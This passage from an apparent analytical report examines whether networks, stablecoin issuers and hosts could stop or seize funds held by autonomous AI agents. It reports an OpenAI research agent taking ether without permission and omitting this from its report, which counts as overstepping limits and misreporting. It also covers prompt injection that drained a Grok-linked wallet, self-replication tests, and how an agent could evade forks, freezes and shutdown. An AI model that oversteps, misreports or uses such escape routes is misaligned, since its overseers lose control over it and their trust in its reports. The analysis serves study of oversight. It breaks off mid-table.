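
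This was easier on Sui than it would be on Ethereum. A Sui transaction at that time needed signatures from validators with two-thirds of the stake to take effect, so validators with a little over one-third could block it by not signing. On Ethereum, censors need more than half of the stake and have to reject other validators' blocks. Sui's node software also let each validator keep a list of addresses to refuse. Validators could check a transaction's sender against this list without running any contract code, which avoided the flaw that had stopped the 2016 plan.

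Sui's validators froze the money by refusing to sign the attacker's transactions, but returning it required a change to the protocol. The validators and the people who had staked coins with them voted on the change, and about 90% of the stake was in favour. The new software accepted two specific transactions as though the attacker had signed them, which moved the money to a wallet that Cetus shared with the Sui Foundation and a security firm. The whole process took just over a week.

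Sui had over a hundred validators, so more than a handful of people were involved. But they had a low threshold, a tool already in the software and hardly any disagreement about who the victim was.

### Juno and Steem: holders who had stolen nothing

On Juno, a small network launched in 2021, the holder who lost money had followed the rules as written, unlike those in the earlier cases, who had taken money from somebody else. Juno gave free tokens to people who had staked ATOM, the currency of a related network, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per account. A Japanese investor received roughly 3 million JUNO because he had spread his ATOM over about fifty accounts. He said he was managing money for clients.

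Many JUNO holders thought he had defeated the purpose of the limit and worried that one person could sell so many tokens at once or dominate the voting. In the spring of 2022, holders voted by a large majority to take all but 50,000 of his tokens. The validators installed software that moved the tokens.

The upgrade sent about $36 million in tokens to an address for which nobody had a key, because somebody had copied a transaction's identifier instead of the address of the contract that was meant to receive them. An irregular state change has no signature to check, and none of the validators noticed the error before the software ran. The network needed another upgrade to recover the tokens.

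Juno's vote is a problem for people who regard override as a remedy for theft, because the investor had not exploited a bug. His key was secure, but he lost his tokens because most other holders preferred a rule that was not in the code.

In 2020, each side in a dispute over Steem, a blogging network, acted against the other's coins. Steem's users elect twenty block producers, with votes weighted by the coins they hold. When the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that held about a fifth of all the coins, the producers froze that holding before he could vote with it. Sun then won the support of several exchanges, which voted with their customers' deposits, and together they elected new producers who lifted the freeze. His opponents copied the ledger to a new network, Hive, but left out his company's coins. In May, Steem's new producers seized millions of coins from opponents' accounts.

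With so few producers, whoever controlled the twenty seats could take money from the other side. They used this power, which might have been reserved for responding to thefts, in a dispute over who ran the network.

### THORChain, where the operators decided against it

THORChain lets people swap coins on one blockchain for coins on another, such as ether for bitcoin, without an exchange company. The thieves who robbed Bybit in 2025 used it to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. The people who run THORChain's nodes halted trading three times, then voted 19 to 18 to reopen it.

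The close vote is poor evidence that THORChain is unstoppable, because the operators did stop the swaps and one changed vote would have reversed the result. It does show that operators may let thieves' swaps through even when they have the power to stop them, evidence of the theft and a sympathetic victim. Some operators thought that a network that turns away one customer will have to turn away others. Operators also earned fees on every swap, including the thieves', so principle was probably not the only motive.

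UA.News reports that in 2026 the investigator ZachXBT found money from the thefts at the exchanges Binance and Bitget at a single address, after it had passed through THORChain.

### How common intervention is, and what makes it quick

| Date | Network | Sum | Who decided | What they did | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–May 2020 | Steem | About a fifth of all coins | 20 elected block producers | Froze a new owner's holding | Days | New producers lifted the freeze, then seized opponents' coins |
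| Spring 2022 | Juno | About 3 million JUNO | Token holders | Seized tokens above a limit | About two months | Tokens first went to the wrong address |
| Early 2025 | THORChain | Part of the Bybit theft | Node operators, 19 to 18 | Halted trading, then reopened it | Three short halts | Swaps resumed |
| May 2025 | Sui | About $223 million | Validators, then a vote by stake | Froze, then seized | Hours to freeze, about a week to seize | About $162 million recovered |
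| December 2025 | Flow | $3.9 million | The network's team, under pressure from partners | Dropped a rollback and restricted accounts | About three days | Recovery uncertain |
| April 2026 | Arbitrum | 30,766 ether | 9 of 12 council members | Seized | Over two days | A court restrained its use |
| August 2026 | Cronos | $120.4 million | Validators | Halted the network and rolled it back | Under 2 hours to halt, 11 to restart | $9.19 million had already left |
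| October 2026 | Arbitrum | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | The council | Seized | 4 hours | Vote on returning it to Binance |

The table cannot show how often networks intervene, because interventions are more likely to make news than thefts that nobody tries to reverse. In November 2025, Bybit's security lab instead searched the code of 166 blockchains with the help of an AI system, checked the results by hand, and found 16 with a built-in way to freeze accounts. It thought another 19 could add one with small changes. Bybit had an interest in the subject because of the theft nine months earlier, but it is unclear which way that would bias the count.

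The larger problem is that the lab counted freeze functions, which are only one way to stop money. Cronos discarded two hours of its ledger without one, and Arbitrum's council added the function it used and removed it within a single transaction. So the one-in-ten figure is better read as the share of networks that have prepared for a freeze than as the share that could carry one out. It also gives a tiny network the same weight as Ethereum.

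Having few decision-makers helps a network act quickly but doesn't guarantee it. Arbitrum's twelve council members took longer to act in April than Sui's validators, who number about a hundred, had the year before. Juno's token holders took months, though they weren't pursuing a thief. Networks acted fastest when it was already settled who could act and how, either openly through an emergency council or less visibly through a list of refused addresses in the node software.

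The longer an intervention takes, the more money a thief can move out of reach. The attacker on Cronos got about 8% of the money out in under two hours, and the one on Sui got out more than a quarter. Kelp's thief could have sold the 30,766 ether or moved it to a new account at any time during those two days but did neither, and it isn't clear why. The council's success in April was therefore partly luck, as was the rescue of The DAO's ether.

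An account holder can look up most of this in advance. Arbitrum publishes the names of its council members and the number of signatures the council needs to act. The same software also runs many smaller networks, called Orbit chains, and Basis Desk points out that whoever owns one of these chains can upgrade it. The owner may be a council or a single company, and a contract's code would look the same in either case.

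## What an AI agent's money depends on

Even on a network without an emergency council or freeze list, an AI agent's money depends on other people. The agent has to hold the money in some asset, sign transactions with a key, run on somebody's computer and find sellers who will accept that asset.

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and costs $1 an hour to run, which is roughly what Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap recent AI model. If the agent earned nothing, its money would last almost fourteen months.

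### Stablecoins and the freeze function

Allen and colleagues report that x402 and similar payment systems for agents run "overwhelmingly" on stablecoins. x402 is named after code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's original rules reserved for browsers that would pay for pages. An agent requests a page or service, the website replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment and gets what it asked for. Payments of a few cents never caught on with people, who found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth the price. An agent can make thousands of these decisions under a policy its user sets once.

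Ether's price can move between the quote and the payment, so sellers and agents prefer a token that stays at a dollar. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that most agent activity takes place on Ethereum and its layer-2 networks, and that Circle's USDC is the dominant currency. Circle, a single company, can therefore freeze much of the money agents use for payments.

The freeze is a check inside the issuer's own contract. Simplified, it looks like this:

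```
freeze(address):
    if the caller is not the issuer's authorised account, reject
    add address to the deny list

transfer(sender, recipient, amount):
    if sender is on the deny list, reject
    subtract amount from sender's balance
    add amount to recipient's balance
```

If the contract also lets the issuer confiscate tokens, the issuer can cancel the agent's balance and give new tokens to a victim.

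An issuer freezes an address by sending a transaction, which on Ethereum can take effect within seconds. Most of the delay comes before that, while somebody traces the address and persuades the issuer or obtains a court order. The agent can move its tokens in one block, and if it does so before the freeze, the issuer freezes an empty address and has to start again with the next one. An issuer also has a separate contract on each network, so freezing an agent's balances on three networks takes three transactions.

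The public ledger helps investigators follow the tokens from one address to the next, but it helps less once the agent has swapped them for ether in a shared pool. The stablecoins then belong to the pool, and the issuer could freeze them only by freezing everyone else's deposits too. An issuer's freeze is therefore most useful against an agent that does not expect it, or against money that cannot move, such as stablecoins in a contract that pays out a fixed sum each month.

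### Savings in something else

An agent can also keep its savings in a different currency from the one it spends. Wu describes a Bitcoin Policy Institute experiment that put 9,000 hypothetical financial decisions to 36 AI models without suggesting a currency. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments, but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings. The institute has an interest in this result, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what an agent does with real money. But the division makes sense for an agent that needs both stable prices and protection against a freeze.

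If the agent in the example kept one week's running costs in stablecoins, an issuer could freeze only $168 of its $10,000. The freeze would interrupt its payments until it converted more of its savings at a new address. But the rest of its savings would be in bitcoin or ether, which might halve in value and cut its fourteen months of running costs to seven.

With some stablecoins, no company can freeze a holder's balance. Allen and colleagues name DAI as a decentralised alternative to USDC and Tether's USDT. Issuers of some of the tokens that back DAI can freeze them, but that would weaken DAI for every holder, so it would be a very poor way to stop one agent.

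Other agents have made money from tokens with no fixed value. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey that promoted a joke currency named GOAT. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the agent issued GOAT itself and that the token's total value peaked at $1 billion in December 2024. But Marino and Juels write that somebody gave the agent a wallet containing GOAT, and that its promotion raised the value to over $1 million. The lower figure probably refers to the agent's own holding. Either way, most of the agent's wealth depended on strangers continuing to buy GOAT, so it could lose that wealth without anyone freezing its funds.

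### Whose signature a payment needs

A stablecoin issuer can freeze only its own token, but a wallet company can block everything in the wallet by refusing to sign transactions. Circle and Coinbase can both do this to the agent wallets described earlier.

An agent that uses a wallet run by a company also depends on that company's suppliers. Wu reports that in October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud service took Coinbase offline within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets four months later. If a similar failure reached those wallets, their agents would be unable to pay anyone, even though nobody had meant to stop them, until Amazon fixed it.

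No company can refuse to sign if the agent's own program creates and keeps the key. This doesn't require a special product. Marino and Juels point out that an agent could write its own payment tools using popular, freely available Ethereum code. Ready-made toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit make the work easier. A developer can connect a toolkit to a key held by either a company or the agent, so the toolkit doesn't determine who can refuse a payment.

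Nobody seems to have a good count of agents in each group. Wu finds that most agents have spending limits and a list of approved actions, which suggests that their owners want to stay in control. The UK's AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 published tools that connect AI models to financial services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that new tools increasingly let a model carry out transactions rather than just read data, with the sharpest rise between June and July 2025. This is evidence that more agents can order payments, but not that more of them have a key no human can use.

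If the agent keeps its key on an ordinary rented server, the host's staff may be able to copy it, so some builders put the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites the agent tee_hee_he, whose program created its Ethereum key and its password for the social network X inside an Intel TEE. No developer could act as the agent while it ran, but the design included a timed release for recovering these credentials, so its builders had given up control only temporarily.

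### What happened to the agents of Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a larger test of the same idea. Marvin Tong and others at Phala Network, which rents out computing in TEEs, launched it in December 2024 as a contest in which agents had to earn their own living. Hu and Rong collected more than 17,000 posts by the original agent from January to April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana network and interviewed core developers. The agents followed these rules:

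1. A new agent creates its own joke currency on Solana and opens an account on X, using a password generated inside the TEE.
2. It posts jokes and news to attract buyers for the currency, and rents computing from Phala out of its own funds.
3. If the currency's total value reaches $500,000, the agent's program produces one or more children. Each has its own wallet and currency, and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings.
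4. If the currency misses that target within a set time, for instance 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. Its remaining money goes into a common fund.

The software carried out these steps as intended. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. At $1 an hour, that would pay for 13 years if the wallet kept its value, which is doubtful because the agent's business was joke currencies.

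Spore.fun showed that an agent could keep its key in a TEE, pay for its own computer and start successors, but not that the agents could manage without people. Traders' bots bought up new currencies in the same block they appeared in, leaving ordinary buyers with nothing. The human developers had to write new launch procedures twice before the successors had a reasonable chance. Although the project's rule was that only AI may create AI, the later generations existed partly because humans had repaired the program.

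Hu and Rong report that the developers also had a kill switch that could terminate any agent "at will". A year later, Hu and Long cited the Spore.fun study as evidence of agents that had their own wallets and paid for their own computing "with no human able to reach in and stop them". The study does not support the last part of that claim, even though Hu was an author of both works. A developer could leave out the switch, but Spore.fun does not show how an agent without one would fare.

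X also had power over the agents. It limits an account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and since April 2025 has banned "inauthentic" accounts. An agent that lost its account would keep its key and balance but lose its main way of finding buyers, and would eventually run out of money for rent.

Ordinary users of X found that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it often enough, because the agents stored replies and drew on them when writing new posts. Someone who can change what an agent posts may also be able to change whom it pays, as AIxbt's attacker did, even if the key to its wallet is in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

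### Who can stop an agent in a sealed processor

Without a kill switch, the most obvious person to stop a TEE-hosted agent is the machine's owner, who can cut the power. This may be difficult because the TEE also hides the program, and a hosting firm with thousands of customers may not know which of them is the agent. If the agent pays its rent in cryptocurrency from an address that investigators are watching, they can see on the ledger which hosting service to contact.

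A TEE proves what it is running by signing a statement with a private key built into the hardware. If the processor's maker had kept a copy of that key, it could pass off an ordinary computer as a TEE, and an agent that moved there would reveal the key to its wallet. Attackers may also find a flaw in the hardware that exposes the wallet key. Either would be worse for the agent than a power cut, because whoever learned the wallet key could take the money.

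An agent's money can also depend on the network that rents out the TEEs. To avoid losing the money when a machine breaks, builders can use a service that passes the key to a replacement after checking that the new machine runs the approved program. But whoever sets the rules of that service can refuse to release the key, or approve a new program that lets them take the money.

### The model

If the company that supplies an agent's AI model closes the agent's account, the agent could switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Using outside data, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. An agent that lost access to a closed model would therefore become less capable, but could probably still do simple work.

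The agent would then need someone to run the open model for it. Hu and Long point to Venice.ai, which sells access to such models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. Venice.ai is a business, though, and could refuse payments from a particular address. An agent could avoid this by renting processors and running the model itself, but that would probably cost more than using a large service shared by thousands of customers.

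Open models also don't have to come from a single company. Wu reports that more than 70 independent operators jointly trained Covenant-72B, which performed as well as some commercially used open models on standard tests. A government that persuaded the large companies to stop publishing their models would therefore not end the supply completely, and it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

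### Whether an agent could copy itself elsewhere

An agent that can move to another machine depends less on any one host. AISI tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, its 2025 set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. One task requires the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud company.

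AISI has reported results over time for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The best models were good at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model must complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

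The cost of a working copy depends heavily on the agent's success rate at the later steps. Suppose copying takes four steps and the agent has a 60% chance at each, independently of the others. It would complete all four in about 13% of attempts, so it would need about eight attempts, on average, per working copy. If its chance at the last two steps were only 20%, it would succeed in 1.4% of attempts and need about 70. At $50 an attempt, a working copy would cost about $400 in the first case and $3,500 in the second. An agent with $10,000 could afford either, so a low success rate would protect people mainly if failed attempts led someone to notice the agent.

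These results are also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent must start copies faster than people shut them down to survive. If each attempt took a day, the stronger agent would produce a copy about every eight days. One investigator who found and closed a copy each week could keep up with it, but not if every copy also made copies.

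A model that can copy itself will not necessarily try, and AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. However, Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. That agent was not copying itself, but it was using somebody else's computers to acquire money, and both would help an agent survive.

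An agent that copies itself also puts its money at risk. If every copy has the same key, anyone who breaks into one machine can take everything, so each added copy makes the shared balance harder to protect. Giving each copy its own wallet limits a thief or a court to one share, but a copy with little money may soon have to shut down.

### Earning enough to continue

Savings run out, so an agent also needs income to keep running. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. Even leading agents completed only 2.5% of them. They also cite a developer who said his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, the agent in the example would spend $168 a week, so the same earnings would leave about $32 for all other expenses.

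Both figures come from 2025, and agents have improved since then. An agent could also profit in one narrow trade while failing at most others. But the blog money came through a publishing platform, which could have closed the account or kept the payment. Qu and colleagues find that most existing agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules. Somebody could end such an agent by cutting off its income and waiting for its savings to run out.

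The agent's income may also lead the authorities to a person. In 2019 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency extended its rules for money-transmitting businesses to services that anonymise cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues explain that the later prosecutions over Tornado Cash relied on the idea that the developers had operated a service, not merely written code. A developer who maintains an agent and collects its profits looks much more like an operator than one who released it and left.

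### Exchanges, cloud firms and computing paid for in cryptocurrency

Exchanges can leave an agent unable to pay sellers who want ordinary money. Cloud firms have similar power because they can close an account or ask for an identity document. Qu and colleagues suggest that cloud firms could also look for unusual patterns of machines renting machines and require a human check before certain purchases.

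Such checks work only if the agent cannot find a person to pass them. Agents can already use websites to hire people for tasks in the physical world, and some of those people might agree to open an account. But the police can question each helper, and a helper might keep the agent's money.

Sellers who accept cryptocurrency further reduce an agent's dependence on exchanges. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many AI models, takes such payments, and networks such as Akash and io.net let owners rent out spare machines for tokens. An agent that can buy both its model and its server this way doesn't need dollars. If it holds enough of the tokens these sellers accept, it may also go long periods without needing an exchange.

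These markets are smaller and less stable than they look. According to Wu, io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Akash earned around $1 million from renting out computing in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell afterwards. Chutes, a similar service on the Bittensor network, paid its computer owners 20 to 40 times as much in newly issued tokens as it earned from customers. If those tokens lost their value, many owners would switch off their machines or charge far more, and an agent on a tight budget might not be able to afford the new price.

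Two thousand active machines are far too few to replace Amazon, but a single agent that uses two or three could easily hide among them. Wu finds that most of the machines are in OECD countries, broadly the rich democracies. This helps investigators somewhat, because courts there can usually enforce an order. Investigators would still have to find the right machine, and then find the next one if the agent had moved before the order arrived.

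The table below lists the agent's dependencies. The times are rough estimates, counted from when the person concerned has found the agent and decided to act. Finding the agent and deciding to act will often take much longer than the act itself.

| What the agent depends on | Who can act, and how | How fast | Could the agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | The issuer can freeze them, and sometimes seize them | Seconds to minutes | For savings, yes. For payments it would be difficult, because x402 runs mostly on stablecoins |
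| A company wallet | The company can refuse to sign | At once | Yes, if its own program keeps the key |
| The network | Validators, users or, on some layer-2 networks, an emergency council can block, freeze or seize | Hours to months | No, but it can choose a network where intervention is harder |
| A sealed processor | The maker, or someone who finds a flaw, might learn the key and take the money | Unpredictable | Yes, but an ordinary host could then copy the key |
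| A server | The host can switch it off | Minutes | No, but it may be able to change hosts |
| An AI model | The company that runs the model can close the account | At once | It needs some model, but could run an open one on rented machines |
| Its developer | The developer can use a kill switch or change the program | At once | Yes, if the developer gave up both powers |
| Income | Platforms such as X can suspend its account | At once, but the agent continues until its savings run out | For a time: almost fourteen months in the example |
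| Exchanges and sellers | They can refuse to trade | At once, with the same delay | Partly, if it can buy computing with cryptocurrency |

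## Whether funds held by an AI agent would meet the 2016 conditions

An AI agent that keeps its savings in ether, has the only copy of its key and can change hosts does not depend on any one company. Ethereum's users could still take its ether by changing the network's rules, as they did to The DAO's attacker. But several conditions made this easier in 2016. Users had weeks to act and a list of accounts, the sum at stake was huge, most people recognised the attack as theft, and the victims were known. The community was also small, with trusted leaders, and there were hardly any bystanders to hurt. There is no known case of a network voting on whether to take an AI agent's funds, so the evidence on whether these conditions would hold again has to come from cases with human holders.

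### The modern equivalent of The DAO theft

Size is the easiest condition to check. The attacker took about 3.64 million of the roughly 82 million ether that existed in 2016, or 4.4%. A German market report, *Ether Kurs* (2026), puts the supply at 122.3 million ether in late November 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops to $1,413.95, a fresh 52-week low* (2026) gives the price on 4 December. The same share today would be:

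```
4.4% × 122.3 million ether       = about 5.38 million ether
5.38 million ether × $1,413.95   = about $7.6 billion
```

The dollar value changes quickly. Three days earlier the same ether was worth $9.1 billion. At ether's record price of $4,953.73, which a second *Ether Kurs* article (2026) dates to August 2025, it would have been worth $26.7 billion. The share of all ether is a better guide to whether other holders would feel threatened, because someone with 4.4% has the same weight in the network at any price.

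Real agent cases have involved tiny sums by comparison. The table includes a wallet, linked to the chatbot Grok, that lost tokens in May 2026.

| Agent | Sum involved | In ether, at $1,413.95 | The modern DAO equivalent is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Over $1 million | About 707 | 7,600 times |
| Lobstar Wilde | About $450,000 | About 318 | 17,000 times |
| Grok's wallet | About $174,000 | About 123 | 44,000 times |
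| AIXBT | 55 ether, then about $100,000 | 55 | 98,000 times |

All four together come to about 1,200 ether. The Bybit thieves took more than 300 times as much, and Ethereum's users still did not fork. The site index.vn gives a higher figure for Truth Terminal's wallet, about $40 million, but dates it to April 2024, six months before the agent's best-known token existed. Even $40 million would be about half a percent of $7.6 billion.

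An agent is unlikely to accumulate billions by selling blog posts or promoting joke currencies. It could do so by theft or, like The DAO, by managing other people's money. If it managed deposits, the depositors would have a claim to the ether, so its funds would meet the conditions about both size and victims.

### What the agents lost, and what came back

Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens by mistake. Its maker, Nik Pash, describes the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave it 5% of the supply. After a crash, the agent no longer had any record of this gift. When somebody on X asked it for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, it bought roughly $300 worth of the token (Marino and Juels give the intended tip as $100). It checked its balance only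 after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* values the tokens at about $250,000. The recipient sold them for only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once. Whichever paper value is right, nobody could have sold the tokens for that much that day. Pash does not report getting any of them back. But the publicity set off a burst of trading, and the agent earned a fee on every trade. By the end of the day, its wallet held over $300,000.

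The AI agent AIXBT lost 55 ether in March 2025. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, its maintainer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and blamed someone who had broken into the agent's control panel and entered two malicious replies. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions new keys and security upgrades but does not mention any recovery of the funds.

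The Grok case is the only one of the four in which a thief gave money back. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), somebody posted an instruction in Morse code that got Grok to order a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankr, a service that gives X accounts a wallet, signed and sent it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the thief sold the tokens and later returned about 80% of the money. A group of DRB holders said he offered this only after they had identified him. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the recovery depended on people coordinating after the payment, because no limit had stopped it.

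Some people consider Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Nobody stole its money, but it never had sole control of it. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey later sold its holding of Fartcoin, another joke currency. A court seeking the funds could have sent its order to Ayrey.

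None of these accounts mentions anyone asking a network to step in. The one partial recovery came from pressure on a person who wanted to stay anonymous. If the thief had been an AI agent, the victims could have put that pressure only on its developer, if it had one they could find.

### Time, known addresses and the speed of an agent

The DAO's rules delayed the attacker for at least 41 days, but an agent with an ordinary account can move its ether in the next block. Marino and Juels describe agents that continuously watch the ledger, social media and prices, and act on what they find faster than people can. Such an agent could just as easily watch Ethereum developers' public discussions.

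This is a serious problem for a fork that lists the accounts to empty. If the agent had nearly a week's notice, as in 2016, and found its address on the list, it could move its funds to another address in about twelve seconds.

The agent would not have to be very capable to do this. A human thief could get the same protection from a short program that checks a published file and moves the balance when the address holding it appears there. A capable agent would probably be more useful for what comes next, such as choosing which networks to move the money to and how to swap it along the way.

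Splitting the money up would be inexpensive but would achieve little by itself. A simple transfer on Ethereum uses 21,000 units of gas, so at a fee of a billionth of an ether per unit, 10,000 transfers to new accounts would cost 0.21 ether, or about $300. But the ledger would show where every coin had gone, and software can empty 10,000 accounts as easily as it emptied 116. The agent would have to keep moving the ether or mix it with other people's. North Korean hackers already pass stolen money through intermediary addresses to hide the trail, according to a Communications of the ACM report on the Bybit theft.

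One way people can make up for being slow is to decide in private. Arbitrum's council debated for more than two days before it seized the Kelp thief's ether, and the ether was still there when it acted. An agent cannot react to a debate it cannot read. Its speed should therefore protect its money better on Ethereum, where a fork needs thousands of people to know about it, than on a network where nine people can act by themselves.

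People can also set up safeguards before anything goes wrong. A wallet contract that delays large withdrawals by two weeks would give them roughly the kind of delay they had in 2016. An agent built to escape control would avoid such a wallet, but many owners would want one to protect themselves from mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms that control how their tokens move could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, when a payment looks unusual.

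Defenders can use fast software too. In July 2023, thieves exploited a flaw in a programming language to take about $52 million from several DeFi projects, including the exchange Curve. An anonymous trader's bot got ahead of some of the thieves' transactions, and the trader helped return part of the money, according to Fortune (2023). This works when anyone can copy the thief's transaction and take the money first. It would not work against an agent moving ether out of its own account, because a bot cannot sign a transaction with a key it does not have.

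Speed may matter less than how long people take to notice. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a trading app and test it on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model needed test ether for the fees and had no permission to take it from other people's wallets. After failing to get free tokens, it derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, lists of words that anyone can use to reconstruct a key. Its search returned 362 addresses, and it spent ether from one of them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* adds that the model's final report left out where the ether came from, and that OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September.

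That was 91 days later, more than twice as long as The DAO's rules held the stolen ether. Sepolia's ether has little real value, so nobody had much reason to watch it, and people would surely notice the loss of billions sooner. But an agent that stole small amounts from forgotten wallets might finish before anyone started to discuss a remedy.

### Wrongdoing, victims and bystanders

The OpenAI case also shows how hard it can be to agree on whether an agent has stolen anything. In its reasoning about whether spending the ether was ethical, the model described funds behind a public phrase as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI disagreed, saying the model had substituted its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission. OpenAI's position is sound, but a community asked to fork would first have to settle that dispute, then identify the account holder when anyone could have had the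 key.

People would find it even harder to agree on taking money that an agent had earned. The agent Lobstar Wilde received gifts and trading fees. It also hired strangers for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for thirty minutes without a phone, and paid them $500 each. If people later decided that the agent was dangerous, taking back what it had spent would punish workers who had done nothing wrong. Taking what was left would harm fewer people, but there would be no victim to give it to.

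A fork could destroy the ether instead, or lock it where nobody could spend it. Other holders would profit a little, because each remaining coin would be a larger share of the total. If a fork destroyed 4.4% of all ether, that share would grow by about 4.6%. Holders would therefore have a financial reason to find a rich agent guilty, and the agent's defenders would point this out.

An agent may well have defenders. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals. The same society exterminates feral pigs and protects wild horses as part of its heritage, and they expect people to defend some agents as "digital wildlife". This is speculation, but Lobstar Wilde had 17,000 followers within days, and some buyers of its token would have lost money if somebody had shut it down.

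### Could fear replace the missing conditions?

People who expect an override can reply that a dangerous agent might unite a community better than a theft does. In 2016, people who held no DAO tokens could blame the investors for their own losses, but an agent that paid for attacks on power stations would make everyone a potential victim. Governments would also press exchanges, stablecoin issuers and the companies that run many validators to support a fork, and their support would help it succeed.

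Fear of an AI agent could plausibly lead people to intervene even if the sum were small, since an agent with 1,000 ether might worry them more than a thief with a million. It could also lead them to intervene when there was no one to repay, since they would be acting to prevent harm rather than to return property.

The Bybit theft is evidence against relying on fear to bring about a fork, since there was no fork even though the suspected thief was a nuclear-armed government. It isn't a clean test, because a fork would probably have failed to recover the ether anyway. Fear can make people more willing to act, but they would still need to know which account to empty, and the money would have to stay there until they emptied it.

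People would also have to share the same fear, but Marino and Juels acknowledge the view that critics have exaggerated the risks of AI. Since an address doesn't show whether its owner is an agent, a frightened community could take an innocent person's ether by mistake. If the agent's server were easy to find, most people would presumably rather switch it off than change Ethereum's rules.

### An agent that helps to decide

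An agent with a large enough holding could take part in the decision about its own money. For example, BitMine, a company that buys ether as an investment, held 6,093,204 ether in late November 2026, according to *Ether Kurs*. That is 4.98% of the supply and more than the modern equivalent of The DAO theft. BitMine had staked 5,227,037 of its ether, and Ethereum's rules would let an agent with the same holding stake as much.

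An agent with even a modest stake could overcome weak censorship. If it had 5% of the stake and every other validator left out its payments, one of its own validators would propose a block after 20 blocks on average, or four minutes, and could include the payments.

Strong censorship is different, because the other validators would also reject the agent's blocks. If they have staked 40 million ether, the agent would have to stake another 40 million to match them. That is about a third of all ether and would cost $57 billion at the price on 4 December, assuming the agent's own purchases didn't raise the price. Staking 20 million ether, worth $28 billion, would give it a third of the enlarged total, which is enough to delay finality for the others but not to force its payments into the ledger.

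The agent could not veto a hard fork, however much ether it staked, because people could install software that removed its stake along with its other ether. Staking would make this easier, since Ethereum limits how quickly validators can withdraw and the agent could no longer move its staked ether within twelve seconds. If people could tell which validators belonged to the agent, they would have a list of accounts and time to act, as they did with The DAO's attacker.

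Votes weighted by coins are easier to capture. Few people took part in the 2016 poll, so a holder with several million ether might have decided it alone. The attacker presumably couldn't vote with the stolen coins, because The DAO's rules had locked them, but an agent with ether in its own account could. In a vote as close as THORChain's, an agent might need only one extra node. The exchanges that helped Justin Sun take over Steem voted with their customers' coins, and an agent that managed other people's deposits might be able to do the same.

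A community that lost a vote to an agent could copy the ledger without the agent's coins, as Sun's opponents did with his company's coins. This would work only if enough users and businesses moved to the copy. Buying votes to prevent a fork might also provoke one, because it would give people a good reason to fear the agent.

A rich human could also buy votes or stake, and in 2018 opponents of Parity's rescue worried about bribery. Unlike an agent without an owner, a person or company can be sued or shamed for buying influence. A large holder's ability to influence a decision about itself is a weakness in how networks decide, whether or not the holder is an AI.

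### Three agents compared

Suppose one agent steals 50,000 ether, worth about $71 million, and leaves it in a single contract on Ethereum. A second earns $10 million lawfully and spreads it over 200 addresses on five networks, and people later think the agent is dangerous. A third puts 1,000 ether into an immutable contract that pays 10 ether for each successful attack on a power station. The entries are inferences from the earlier cases.

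| | Stolen ether in one contract | Lawful earnings on five networks | Contract that pays for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
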